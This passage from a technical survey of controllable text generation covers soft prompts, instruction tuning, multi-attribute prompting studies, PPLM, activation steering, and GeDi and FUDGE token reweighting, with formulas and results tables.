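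Film words appeared in about 3% of DisCup's outputs, even though its prompt and classifier were both trained on film reviews. DisCup also improved control over sentiment. The share of positive outputs rose from 78.1% with an ordinary soft prompt to 95.0% for neutral openings, and from 40.9% to 65.0% for openings that tend to lead to negative text. Perplexity also rose, from 38 to 49 for positive text.

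DisCup uses the classifier only during training, so it generates text nearly as fast as the base model. It took 0.94 seconds to produce 20 tokens, compared with 0.78 for GPT-2 alone. Once the classifier was trained, a thousand unlabelled web texts were enough to train a competitive prompt.

DisCup's supervision comes from a classifier, whereas a plain or contrastive prefix learns directly from sorted texts. If the classifier wrongly gives a harmless word a low score, training lowers that word's probability, and no one can see this by reading the resulting vectors.

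### How plain requests came to work

GPT-2 continued any written prompt as if it were the start of a document. When Qian and colleagues put "This is a negative review:" before their openings, the share of negative outputs rose from 43.8% to 71.6%. But "This is a non-toxic comment:" raised toxicity from 57.4% to 62.3%. One plausible reason is that people often label reviews as negative or positive, but rarely call a comment non-toxic unless toxicity is already the subject.

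Even a label that worked could appear in the generated text. One GPT-2 output contained the phrase "therefore the negative review, for lack of a better term".

A *zero-shot* prompt only describes the task, for example "Rewrite this email politely." A *few-shot* prompt also shows the model worked examples, such as three blunt emails, each followed by a polite version. Neither changes the model's weights. The examples are in effect a small training set, and they can have the same faults. If all three polite emails address customers, the model's rewrite of a fourth email may well sound like customer service.

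Few-shot prompts are also limited by how much text a model can process at once. GPT-3's limit was 2,048 tokens, so it could not use a large set of examples. On SuperGLUE, few-shot GPT-3 scored 71.8, while a fine-tuned T5 model one-sixteenth its size scored 89.3.

OpenAI then trained GPT-3 to treat a request as a request. *Testing and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2024) describes the recipe for the resulting model, InstructGPT:

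1. People write good answers to sample requests, and GPT-3 is trained further on these demonstrations.
2. People compare several of the model's answers to the same request and mark which they prefer. A reward model learns to predict their choices.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model.

Training on requests and answers is called instruction tuning, and steps 2 and 3 are a form of preference training. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), GPT-3 could do tasks such as summarising code, but it needed more careful prompting. InstructGPT could do these tasks when simply asked, although few of its training examples involved code. When the prompt asked for respectful text, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but OpenAI's tests found no such improvement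 for bias.

The choice of training requests also mattered. OpenAI trained versions of GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two collections of public language datasets rewritten as instructions. On requests from OpenAI's customers, these versions did slightly worse than the model trained only on demonstrations, and people clearly preferred InstructGPT to them.

The supervision for a written prompt comes from these demonstrations and preferences, together with the pretraining text. Someone who trains a soft prompt for one attribute can inspect the labelled texts or the classifier used for it, but someone who types "be respectful" can't, and most of the preference data was never about respect in particular. Labellers compare whole answers, so their preferences don't separate respectfulness from clarity or thoroughness. This gives some reason to doubt that a model can change one of these qualities without changing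 the others.

### Asking for two attributes at once

*Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (Labroo, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models follow a request for one attribute less closely when the prompt also mentions another. It uses three pairs of attributes that seem independent: humour and persuasiveness, clarity and politeness, and formality and assertiveness. The prompts ask for each attribute at a level from 0 (absent) to 4.

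For each input, a model writes five versions, one for each level of the target attribute. It does this once with no mention of a second attribute, and again with that attribute held at a fixed level. GPT-4.1 then ranks the versions by comparing them in pairs, with each pair shown in both orders. The score is the Spearman correlation between the requested order and the judged order, where 1 means the orders match and 0 means they are unrelated.

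These are the average scores for 75 story openings. The first number in each cell is for the target attribute alone, and the second is for the same attribute when the prompt also sets its partner:

| Target attribute | Llama 3.2 11B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | 0.81 → 0.36 | 0.95 → 0.81 | 0.92 → 0.90 |
| Persuasiveness | 0.80 → 0.59 | 0.97 → 0.69 | 0.93 → 0.85 |
| Clarity | 0.45 → −0.01 | 0.92 → 0.35 | 0.89 → 0.74 |
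| Politeness | 0.84 → 0.71 | 0.98 → 0.86 | 0.96 → 0.95 |
| Formality | 0.93 → 0.77 | 1.00 → 0.96 | 0.98 → 0.96 |
| Assertiveness | 0.67 → 0.51 | 0.98 → 0.93 | 0.97 → 0.91 |

Every score falls, but by very different amounts. Llama loses most of its control over humour while Qwen loses almost none, so the paper's title describes Llama much better than Qwen. Labroo and colleagues suggest that larger or more heavily instruction-tuned models are better at keeping attributes separate. The three models are close in size, so training seems the more likely explanation. Labroo and colleagues also tested smaller models but none above 14 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the much larger models that most people use.

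Clarity is the exception. When Llama wrote arguments, its score for clarity was −0.02 even with no second attribute, so the requested level made no difference. When Gemma turned structured data into text, its score was 0.15 for clarity alone but −0.25 with politeness added, so requests for more clarity then tended to produce less. Perhaps these models write about as clearly as they can by default and have trouble being unclear on purpose, which would leave the judge with little difference to rank.

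Learned prompts also have trouble controlling two attributes at once. Qian and colleagues trained a sentiment prefix and a topic prefix separately, then placed one after the other. When they requested negative sentiment, 66.0% of the outputs had the right sentiment and 64.9% had the right topic. Training the prefixes together raised these figures to 81.2% and 76.9%, but it also raised perplexity from 18 to 41.

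### Asking for a degree

Labroo and colleagues' score depends only on the order of the five versions. A model could get a perfect score of 1 with five texts that barely differ, as long as each is slightly funnier than the one before. Someone who asks for "a bit more formal" also cares how much the formality changes.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, measured how closely Qwen3-8B follows numeric settings in prompts. They took 100 writing requests from real chat logs and added settings such as "formality: 2/7", varying the number from 1 to 7. GPT-5-mini then rated how strongly each output showed the attribute, on the same scale. Each extra point in the request raised the rating by an average of 0.32 points, compared with one point if the model had followed the numbers exactly. Moving the setting from 1 to 7 therefore raised the rating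 by only about two points. The ratings are somewhat noisy, as GPT-5-mini agreed only moderately with human raters.

Their alternative keeps the written phrase, such as "in a formal tone", but amplifies its effect during generation with the formula that Fan and colleagues used to exaggerate a topic tag. The strength can be set from 0 to 3. The rating then rose by 0.61 for each point on the scale, nearly twice as much as before but still well short of 1. The method needs the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide in full.

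Zhang and colleagues also built sliders and switches on top of this method and gave them to 12 people who use chatbots daily. The participants tried to reproduce target texts, each defined by four settings such as audience, tone and format. They matched an average of 3.61 of the four settings with these controls, compared with 3.31 when they could only chat with the model.

People who could keep rephrasing ordinary requests got more than 80% of the way to their targets, even though the model responded weakly to numbers. The test somewhat favored chatting, because the researchers had used the same chat interface to help write the targets. It also counted each setting as either met or missed, so it didn't measure whether people got the degree of formality they wanted.

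### What else a request changes

In these experiments, the researchers measure only what the user asks for. But a prompt can also change qualities it never mentions. Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, call these changes stylistic side effects. They reviewed the prompts in 125 papers on chatbots and found 13 frequently used adjectives, including "friendly", "professional", "expert", "helpful" and "empathetic".

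They then had eight models answer opening messages from everyday conversations and from task requests. The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to newer ones such as Gemma 4 31B, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Each model answered once with an added sentence, such as "Please be friendly in your response", and once without it, and the two answers were about the same length. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, compared both answers and picked the one that showed a given quality more strongly. If the added sentence has no effect on that quality, the answer written with it should win 50% of the time.

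The adjectives worked as intended. Asking for friendliness, for example, made answers friendlier. But they also changed most of the other qualities. Across all pairs of a requested adjective and a different, unrequested one, the win rate differed from 50% by an average of 16.6 percentage points. In 55.8% of the pairs, the shift was at least 10 points and statistically significant.

Many of these shifts are harmless or even welcome. The average counts changes in both directions, and few people would mind a friendly answer that is also more polite. Conflicts arise mostly between social and practical qualities. In everyday conversations, asking for friendliness made answers significantly less professional in six of the eight models. For Gemma 4 31B, the friendly answer won on professionalism only 16% of the time. Asking for professionalism can also make answers less friendly. When Qwen3.5 9B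 was asked to be professional in task requests, its answers won on friendliness 40% of the time.

The effects are hard to guess from the meanings of the adjectives. Cho and colleagues used a model that turns words into vectors to measure how similar the adjectives are in meaning, but this similarity explained only about 13% of the variation in win rates. Some effects also reverse when the requested and measured qualities are swapped. In everyday conversations, asking for helpful answers made them more outgoing, but asking for outgoing answers made them less helpful.

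Cho and colleagues looked for the source of the effects in the wording of answers from one small model, Gemma 4 E4B. Its friendly answers added reassurance, good wishes and words like "wonderful" and "lovely", and the judge rated them less professional. Its expert answers added edge cases and technical detail, which made them less efficient because the useful part was harder to find. Some of the measured effect may also come from the judge, a language model with its own associations between warmth and professionalism.

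The natural remedy is to ask for both qualities, as in "Please be friendly but professional". Cho and colleagues tried this on one strong side effect for each model in each setting. It moved the unrequested quality 28.5 points in the desired direction on average, but weakened the requested one by 13.5 points. They also trained the six open models to prefer the balanced answers, using direct preference optimisation. This corrected the side effect by about as much, 29.8 points, but weakened the requested quality by 26.9 points. In more than half of these cases, the answers showed the requested quality no more strongly than answers written with no style request. In Gemma 4 E4B's answers, professionalism recovered when words like "wonderful" and "great", which had made the answers friendly, disappeared.

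## Guiding generation with a classifier's gradients

PPLM, the Plug and Play Language Model of Dathathri and colleagues, changes a model's activations directly, whereas a prompt changes them through the text that the model processes. While the model generates, an attribute classifier scores the text, and the program adjusts the activations to raise the score, leaving the model's weights fixed. Dathathri and colleagues tested this on a version of GPT-2 with 345 million parameters.

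### How PPLM picks each token

For every token it processes, a transformer computes two vectors at each layer, a key and a value, and stores them. To predict a later token, each layer compares the current position with the stored keys and mixes in the values whose keys match best. Earlier text affects the next token only through these stored vectors, written $H_t$. PPLM adds a correction $\Delta H_t$ to them, which starts at zero, and goes through these steps for each new token:

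1. It runs GPT-2 on the text so far, which gives a probability for every possible next token.
2. The attribute model computes $\log p(a\mid x)$, a score for how likely the text is to have the attribute.
3. The program works backwards through GPT-2 to find the gradient, which is the direction of change in the stored vectors that raises the score fastest. It moves the correction a small step in that direction.
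4. It repeats these three steps with the corrected vectors, for 3 to 10 rounds in all.
5. It runs GPT-2 once more with the final correction and samples the token from the new probabilities.

If $g$ is the gradient of the attribute score with respect to the correction, the update in step 3 is

$$\Delta H_t\leftarrow\Delta H_t+\alpha\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert^{\gamma}}$$

The step size $\alpha$ sets the guidance strength, and $\alpha=0$ leaves GPT-2 unchanged. The denominator is the gradient's length raised to the power $\gamma$. With $\gamma=1$, every step has the same length however steep the gradient is.

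Given the opening "The potato" and a negative sentiment target, PPLM generated the continuation "is a pretty bad idea". With a positive target, it generated text about a potato chip recipe that the narrator's children love.

### Word lists and small classifiers

The simplest attribute model is a bag of words, which is just a list of words about a topic. Its score is the logarithm of the total probability that GPT-2 gives to the listed words as the next token:

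$$\log p(a\mid x)=\log\sum_{j=1}^{k}p_{t+1}(w_j)$$

A bag of words needs no training. Dathathri and colleagues took word lists for seven topics from a vocabulary website. The religion list contains "Bible" and "mosque", but also "habit", "music" and "query", so the meaning of "religion" here depends on who compiled the list.

When PPLM raises the probability of listed words, it also raises that of related words. In a science sample that began "The issue focused", the words "question" and "philosophers" appeared before "laws", the first listed word. A cruder method that multiplies the listed words' probabilities by eleven cannot raise the probability of related words this way. Annotators judged 35.7% of its outputs to be on topic, compared with 47.8% of PPLM's, although PPLM also had the advantage of choosing its best samples.

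The score depends on words, not their meanings. Given the topic "space" and the opening "The pizza", for example, PPLM generated a description of a restaurant with "space for an outdoor space space".

Topic words should appear only occasionally, so PPLM takes smaller steps when a listed word is unlikely to fit, and corrects only the vectors of the last five tokens. A step size that is too large still ruins the text. At $\alpha=0.04$, a science passage about potatoes was readable but scientifically dubious. At 0.1, it consisted almost entirely of the word "experiment". Stopping the updates after 20 tokens reduced this repetition.

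Dathathri and colleagues trained a sentiment classifier that relies on GPT-2 for most of its representation of the text. It averages GPT-2's hidden states over the text and passes the average through a single layer. The classifier's score depends on the next token, but the program draws that token at random, and a gradient cannot pass through a random draw. In place of the drawn token, PPLM uses an average of all the word vectors, weighted by each word's probability. This average matches no actual word, so the gradient is only approximate.

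### Two safeguards for fluency

Gradient ascent makes changes that raise the classifier's score, but some of them don't make the text more positive. Some nonsense will score very high because the classifier was trained only on real sentences. Dathathri and colleagues warn that unchecked ascent soon produces such text, which is a general weakness of optimising against a classifier.

Their first safeguard is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If $p$ is GPT-2's original next-token distribution and $\tilde p$ the altered one, the divergence is

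$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde p\,\|\,p)=\sum_{w}\tilde p(w)\log\frac{\tilde p(w)}{p(w)}$$

The KL divergence between the modified distribution $\tilde p$ and GPT-2's original distribution is zero when the two are the same and grows when $\tilde p$ favours tokens to which GPT-2 gives low probability. PPLM subtracts this divergence, usually multiplied by 0.01, from the attribute score before computing the gradient. Each step then raises the score while keeping the predictions close to the original ones.

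The other safeguard applies when the program samples. It draws the token from a weighted geometric mean of both distributions:

$$p_{\text{final}}(w)\propto\tilde p(w)^{\gamma_{gm}}\,p(w)^{1-\gamma_{gm}}$$

The weight $\gamma_{gm}$ is usually between 0.8 and 0.95. Suppose the altered distribution gives two tokens 50% each, while plain GPT-2 gives one of them 20% and the other 0.1%. With $\gamma_{gm}=0.9$, their final probabilities are 63% and 37%. The mean therefore pulls only weakly towards GPT-2, but it rules out any token to which GPT-2 gives almost no probability.

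Both safeguards keep the output close to text to which GPT-2 assigns high probability, but they can't correct a classifier that misclassifies fluent text, such as harmless sentences in a minority dialect.

### What the gradients added

Dathathri and colleagues compared four versions to separate the effect of the gradients from that of choosing among samples. For reranking, they generated ten samples, discarded repetitive ones and kept those that the attribute model scored highest. Human annotators judged whether each text had the attribute and rated its fluency from 1 to 5.

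| Version | On requested topic | Fluency (topic) | Requested sentiment | Fluency (sentiment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-2 | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| Reranking only | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| Gradient updates only | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| Gradient updates and reranking | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 3.29 |

For topics, nearly all the improvement comes from the gradients. With reranking added, success ranged from 27.2% for military topics to 69.4% for politics. For sentiment, neither gradients nor reranking alone achieved much more than 40%, but together they reached 73.7%, about the same as CTRL.

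The sentiment average combines two very different results. Gradient updates alone raised the share of positive texts from 3.7% to 41.5%, but the share of negative texts only from 34.8% to 37.8%. In a further test, they slightly lowered the share of clickbait texts, from 36.3% to 33.3%. The updates seem to help most with attributes that GPT-2 rarely produces unprompted. These tests were small, however, with 45 samples for each sentiment.

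The updates lowered annotators' fluency rating for sentiment texts from 3.54 to 2.79, but perplexity barely changed, from 42.1 to 41.8. Repetition may explain why perplexity did not reflect the drop, since a repeated phrase is easy to predict but unpleasant to read. The updated texts contained fewer distinct words and word pairs, and fluency partly recovered after reranking removed the most repetitive samples.

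PPLM can use a toxicity classifier with its gradient reversed to steer a language model away from toxic text. This cut toxic outputs from 63.6% to 4.6% when the prompts were nonsense strings designed to provoke racist text. It made no statistically significant difference after ordinary openings that named an ethnic or religious group.

This method takes a lot of computing. The sentiment tests used ten updates per token and ten samples per text, so each token in the final text required about a hundred rounds of running GPT-2 forwards and backwards.

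### What film reviews can teach about other text

Dathathri and colleagues trained their sentiment classifier on sentences from film reviews, then used it to guide GPT-2's continuations of openings such as "The chicken", "The lake" and "The country". The guidance clearly worked on subjects other than film. The positive continuation of "The chicken" called the meat "wonderfully moist", a phrase that would be rare in film reviews. GPT-2's hidden states for praise of food probably resemble those for praise of films, so a classifier that detects one also responds to the other.

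Such a classifier cannot learn how a word's meaning changes outside its training data. "Unpredictable" is praise for a plot but a complaint about a car's brakes, and film reviews contain only the first use. Film reviews also leave negative sentiment partly undefined, because reviewers express opinions. The negative continuation of "The chicken" was about chickenpox and a bad flu season, and the training labels don't establish whether bad news of this kind counts as negative sentiment.

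The classifier may also pull the text towards the subject of its training data. Steered towards positive sentiment, PPLM continued "The food is awful" with "but there is also the music, the story and the magic!" and went on to praise a rock musical. That sample used a step size two or three times the usual one, and a single sample can't show how often the subject shifts like this. Zhang and Song counted film words in the output of soft prompts trained on reviews, but Dathathri and colleagues made no such count for PPLM.

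Their automatic evaluation would not have revealed the problem either, because they had also trained the evaluating classifier on film reviews, though from a different collection. The human judgements are better evidence that control carried over to other subjects.

### From gradients to a fixed direction

Activation steering, like PPLM, changes a model's activations, but it does so without using gradients. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, call PPLM "an early antecedent" of their method, Activation Addition. They run a model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", record the activations at one layer, and subtract one set from the other to get a steering vector. During generation, they multiply this vector by a chosen strength and add it to the activations at the start of the user's prompt.

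PPLM computes a new direction for every token, based on the text so far. A steering vector is computed once, before generation, and applying it then takes only an addition. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) describes steering vectors as lightweight and reusable compared with PPLM. The drawback is that the vector stays the same whatever the text already contains.

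A steering vector for weddings made more than 90% of GPT-2-XL's outputs contain wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without the vector. Sentiment was harder to steer. When Turner and colleagues asked Meta's OPT model to continue positive film reviews in a negative tone, steering raised the success rate from 17.5% to 43.2%, but perplexity rose from 9 to 24.

The supervision here is the pair of prompts, and every difference between them goes into the vector, including differences that have nothing to do with the attribute. The usual remedy is to average over many pairs. This is contrastive activation addition, which, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains, uses hundreds of pairs to get a cleaner estimate. For $N$ pairs with activations $h_i^+$ and $h_i^-$, the vector and its use are

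$$v=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(h_i^+-h_i^-),\qquad x'_t=x_t+\alpha v$$

where $x_t$ is the activation at position $t$ and $\alpha$ is the strength. The program adds the vector at every position after the user's prompt.

### How reliable steering is

Early optimism about steering vectors has faded. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes that their effect varies substantially with the concept, the prompt template, the dataset and the layer.

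In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) measured how much steering a model can take before it loses other abilities. The experiment covered four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven behaviours, including flattery, refusal and hallucination. For each behaviour and direction, Raj chose the steering strength that changed the behaviour most without lowering accuracy on any of three general benchmarks by more than a set limit, then tested the chosen settings on new questions.

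With the loss on benchmarks limited to one percentage point, only 37.5% of the settings still changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit. This rose to 72.7% with a three-point limit and 76.8% with a five-point limit. The one-point result may be low partly because the test required near-certainty that the loss was below the limit, using about 1,200 to 1,500 questions per benchmark. The behavioural effects carried over well to new questions with two fixed answers, but less evenly to free writing. Some settings also damaged abilities outside the three benchmarks.

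*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is a broader comparison of 23 methods on two of Google's Gemma 2 models. Side effects generally grew with the strength of steering, and no steering method had a stronger effect than a good written prompt without also doing more damage. Vectors trained on English usually kept their intended effect when prompts were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish, but for 11 of 13 methods the answers strayed further from the user's request than they did in English.

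Weak steering sometimes improved unrelated abilities, and reversing the vector removed the gain or turned it into a loss. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that concepts overlap inside the model. If so, some side effects come from changing related concepts, and adjusting the steering strength more finely would not remove them.

In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) questions whether a direction stands for a concept at all. Hewitt trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks when applied at four different strengths. Two other vectors each steered towards their own task, but their sum steered towards an unrelated one. Hewitt built these vectors on purpose, so they don't show that ordinary steering vectors behave this way, only that turning up the strength can change which attribute the model produces as well as how much of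 it.

### Letting the push depend on the text

Much recent work gives up the constant push. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, compared a model's activations with and without a written prompt and found that the prompt changes them strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. They therefore trained a small function to set the strength at each token from the current activation:

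$$x'_t=x_t+\alpha\,\max(0,\;w\cdot x_t+b)\,z$$

Here $z$ is the fixed direction, learned together with $w$ and $b$ so that the result imitates the effect of a prompt. In Yang and colleagues' tests on the smaller Gemma model, the version that acts on all layers raised the score for expressing a concept by 1.31 points on a scale from 0 to 2, and lowered fluency by 0.07. A plain difference of averages raised the concept score by only 0.31 and lowered fluency by 0.26. But the learned method lowered relevance to the user's request more, by 0.48 points compared with 0.27.

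The supervision in Heyman and Vandeputte's method is the prompted model's own output, so it probably copies some of the prompt's unintended effects too.

In *Kernelized Activation Steering*, Abdullaev and Pham (2026) also vary the direction, according to where each activation lies relative to two sets of reference examples. In *Beyond Linear Steering*, Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025) return to classifier gradients. They train a small network to recognise several tones from a model's activations, then move the activations along its gradient during generation. This needs much less computation than PPLM because it backpropagates only through the small network rather than through the language model.

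Oozeer and colleagues designed the method for requests that combine several attributes, where averaging separate steering vectors weakens each one. It beat or tied two steering-vector methods on three models when combining up to three tones or debating styles. However, the main score came from another classifier of the same design. In 15 cases with the largest gaps between their method and contrastive activation addition, a language model acting as judge agreed with the classifier only 10 times.

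Other groups have looked for better directions. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found that features from sparse autoencoders steered poorly compared with simpler methods. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) partly rebuts this. It used labelled data to select the features and got results close to those of light fine-tuning. The features had not changed, so much of the earlier weakness lay in choosing and labelling them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) uses no trained directions. It steers with the fixed vectors that individual neurons add to a model's activations, and reports that these work about as well as trained methods.

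Steering can also be built into a model's weights. In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made a small Qwen model better at mathematics by editing its weights to reduce repetitive loops. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (ZhiW, 2026) shows that the edit is equivalent to pushing activations along a fixed direction, by an amount that depends on the current activation.

All these methods need access to the model's internals, whether the direction is fixed or recomputed. Turner and colleagues point out that commercial interfaces generally don't provide this access, so a user who can reach a model only through such an interface can't apply PPLM or a steering vector.

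## Reweighting each next token

Some guidance methods change only the probabilities a model outputs for the next token, leaving its activations alone. They can control a model that runs on someone else's computers, as long as the service reports those probabilities. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) controlled a small version of GPT-3 this way, although OpenAI's interface returned only the 100 most probable tokens at each step.

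### The exact rule

Written out in full, the rule that Yang and Klein apply to each token is

$$p(x_i\mid x_{<i},a)=p(x_i\mid x_{<i})\,\frac{p(a\mid x_{1:i})}{p(a\mid x_{<i})}$$

The numerator is the probability that the finished text will have the attribute if the base model continues from this token without further control. The denominator is the same probability before this token is added. It is equal for all candidate tokens, so it only rescales the results. In the product over a whole text, each numerator cancels the next denominator, which leaves $p(x)\,p(a\mid x)/p(a)$. This equals $p(x\mid a)$, so if the probabilities are correct, sampling one token at a time gives the same distribution as sampling whole texts from the base model and keeping those with the attribute.

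Getting them right is hard, because each one is an average over every possible ending:

$$p(a\mid x_{1:i})=\sum_{x_{i+1:n}}p(x_{i+1:n}\mid x_{1:i})\,p(a\mid x_{1:n})$$

Suppose the text so far is "The soup was not bad". If 60% of the endings the base model would write are positive overall, the correct value is 0.6, even if a sentiment classifier scores the word "bad" as negative. No program can add up all the endings, and complete reviews give a classifier little training on unfinished sentences.

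The other difficulty is the amount of computation. An ordinary classifier scores one text at a time, and GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary, so scoring every candidate would take about 50,000 runs of the classifier for each token of output.

### How GeDi classifies every token at once

GeDi ("generative discriminator") avoids this extra computation by using a small conditional language model as its classifier. Krause and colleagues train the classifier on labelled texts, each with a control code for its class, such as positive or negative. During generation, the program runs the classifier twice on the text so far, once with the code for the wanted class and once with the code for the opposite class. Each run gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, so two runs are enough to classify all the candidates.

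The calculation is the one CTRL uses to guess a text's source. For the wanted class $c$ and a text of $t$ tokens, Bayes' rule gives the posterior

$$p_\theta(c\mid x_{1:t})=\frac{p(c)\,p_\theta(x_{1:t}\mid c)^{\alpha/t}}{\sum_{c'}p(c')\,p_\theta(x_{1:t}\mid c')^{\alpha/t}}$$

where $c'$ runs over both classes. The exponent contains a learned number $\alpha$ and the length $t$. Without it, small differences would multiply over a long text until the posterior was almost always close to 0 or 1. GeDi then combines the posterior with the base model:

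$$p_w(x_t\mid x_{<t},c)\propto p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\,p_\theta(c\mid x_{1:t})^{\omega}$$

The exponent $\omega$ is the guidance strength. Setting $\omega=1$ follows Bayes' rule, and higher values exaggerate the classifier's opinion.

Here is an invented example with a guide trained on film reviews. It covers three candidates for the first token, with equal priors, $\alpha=1$ and $\omega=2$:

| Word | Guide, positive code | Guide, negative code | Class score | Base model | Result over these three words |
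|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.98 |
| cinematic | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.015 |
| awful | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.006 |

The class score of "good" is 0.30 divided by the sum of 0.30 and 0.10, which is 0.75. Squaring this score and multiplying it by the base probability gives 0.169. The same steps give 0.0025 for "cinematic" and 0.001 for "awful". Dividing each product by the total gives the last column.

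The guide assigns "cinematic" twenty times the probability that the base model does, because it was trained only on film reviews. But this probability is the same under both codes, so the effect of the film training cancels out and the class score is a neutral 0.50. Among these three words, the share of "cinematic" falls slightly, from 2.4% to 1.5%. Sampling directly from the guide with the positive code would raise that share to 38%.

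Krause and colleagues saw the same difference. When the guide generated text alone, it tended to turn any opening into a film review. When it guided GPT-2 from an opening about a machine-learning paper, the text discussed deep learning and still had the requested sentiment. Guided continuations of book chapters also kept the style of a book.

The cancellation works only for words equally common in both classes. If "cinematic" had a probability of 0.20 in positive reviews but 0.05 in negative ones, its class score would be 0.80, higher than the score for "good". The guide treats every difference between the two sets of training texts, including accidental ones, as part of the attribute.

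### Training and tuning the guide

A conditional language model can be good at writing reviews but poor at telling them apart, since most of the words in a review say little about its class. Krause and colleagues therefore train the guide on two losses. The generative loss $\mathcal{L}_g$ is the same next-token loss as CTRL's, averaged over the tokens in each text and then over all the texts. The discriminative loss penalises the guide for assigning a text to the wrong class:

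$$\mathcal{L}_d=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\frac{1}{p_\theta(y_k\mid s_k)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of training texts, $s_k$ is the whole of the $k$-th text and $y_k$ is its correct class. Training minimises the mixture $\lambda\mathcal{L}_g+(1-\lambda)\mathcal{L}_d$. With $\lambda=1$, the guide learns only to predict text. Krause and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.6 or 0.8 for most experiments.

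GeDi's recommended guidance strength is $\omega=30$, far above the $\omega=1$ of Bayes' rule. At that setting, guidance multiplies the weight of a token with a class score of 0.75 by about 190,000 times as much as that of a token with a score of 0.50. The effect is weaker in a long text, because the exponent $\alpha/t$ brings the candidates' scores closer together.

GeDi also filters the vocabulary. It ranks tokens by class score and keeps the highest ones until they hold 20% of the reweighted probability. It keeps any other token with a class score above 0.8 and discards the rest. It also penalizes repetition. Yang and Klein note that GeDi performs strongly but relies on several heuristics. These settings are far enough from the exact rule that the formula alone cannot explain GeDi's results.

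### GeDi's speed, toxicity and topic tests

GeDi is fast because the guide is much smaller than the model it controls. GPT2-XL, the largest GPT-2 model, took 0.060 seconds per token on its own and 0.095 seconds with GeDi. PPLM, with ten gradient updates per token, took 3.116 seconds, about 33 times as long as GeDi.

For detoxification, Krause and colleagues trained the guide on online comments that people had labelled as toxic or non-toxic. They took openings from toxic comments, but chose ones that were not clearly toxic themselves. Annotators rated 100 continuations from each model:

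| Model | Toxicity (1 to 3, lower is better) | Linguistic quality (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 1.45 | 3.23 |
| GeDi, mixed loss ($\lambda=0.6$) | 1.17 | 3.44 |
| GeDi, generative loss only ($\lambda=1$) | 1.13 | 3.25 |

Since the lowest possible rating is 1, GeDi removed roughly two thirds of the toxicity that annotators found, without reducing quality. The discriminative loss did not help here, as the guide trained without it had a slightly lower toxicity rating.

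The mixed loss did help with topics. Krause and colleagues trained a guide on news articles about world affairs, sport, business and science. They put a topic's name before each article and used the codes "true" and "false" to mark whether it matched, rather than giving each topic its own code. According to a separate classifier, 74% of the outputs were on the requested topic with the mixed loss, and 61% with the generative loss alone. Annotators' relevance ratings for sport, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 1.31 for GPT2-XL alone to 3.81 with guidance. For business they rose from 1.95 to 4.41, although linguistic quality fell from 3.44 to 3.21.

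Because the topic is an ordinary word, a user can replace it with one that was not a topic in the guide's training. After a few hours of training on the four news topics, the guide could steer GPT2-XL towards "space", "history", "cars" and "climate". This worked well for short, neutral openings such as "In a shocking finding" but less well for longer ones. Krause and colleagues tried only topics that fit in a single token. CTRL was trained on many more codes but worked poorly with codes that were not in its training.

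### FUDGE and the finished text

Yang and Klein's method, FUDGE, trains an ordinary classifier to estimate the probability used in the exact rule. They label every opening fragment of a training text, from the first token onward, with the label of the complete text. The classifier learns to predict from a fragment such as "The soup was not" which label the complete text is likely to have. To limit computation, it scores only the base model's 200 most probable next tokens.

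A perfect version of GeDi's guide would also account for later tokens, since the probability of an opening under a code already averages over everything that could follow. But that average would cover endings from the labelled texts, while the exact rule needs endings that the base model would generate. Yang and Klein removed this mismatch for two of their tasks by training the classifier on 10 million texts generated by GPT-2 itself.

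Writing in metre and rhyme requires looking ahead. Yang and Klein gave GPT-2 the first line of a rhyming couplet and asked for a second line with the right metre and rhyme that also ended the sentence. They trained a classifier for each requirement and added the logarithms of the three scores, which treats the requirements as independent. Their method, FUDGE, succeeded 44% of the time. A fine-tuned GPT-2 succeeded 21% of the time, and plain GPT-2 and PPLM never did. In one couplet, the second line had three syllables left and had to rhyme with "fear". Instead of writing "clear" immediately, FUDGE wrote "pretty" first, so that the rhyme came at the end of the line.

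On PPLM's topic test, annotators judged 74% of FUDGE's outputs to be on topic, compared with 45% for PPLM without reranking. FUDGE's outputs were also slightly more fluent, and it produced all 420 samples in 15 minutes, while PPLM took a few hours.

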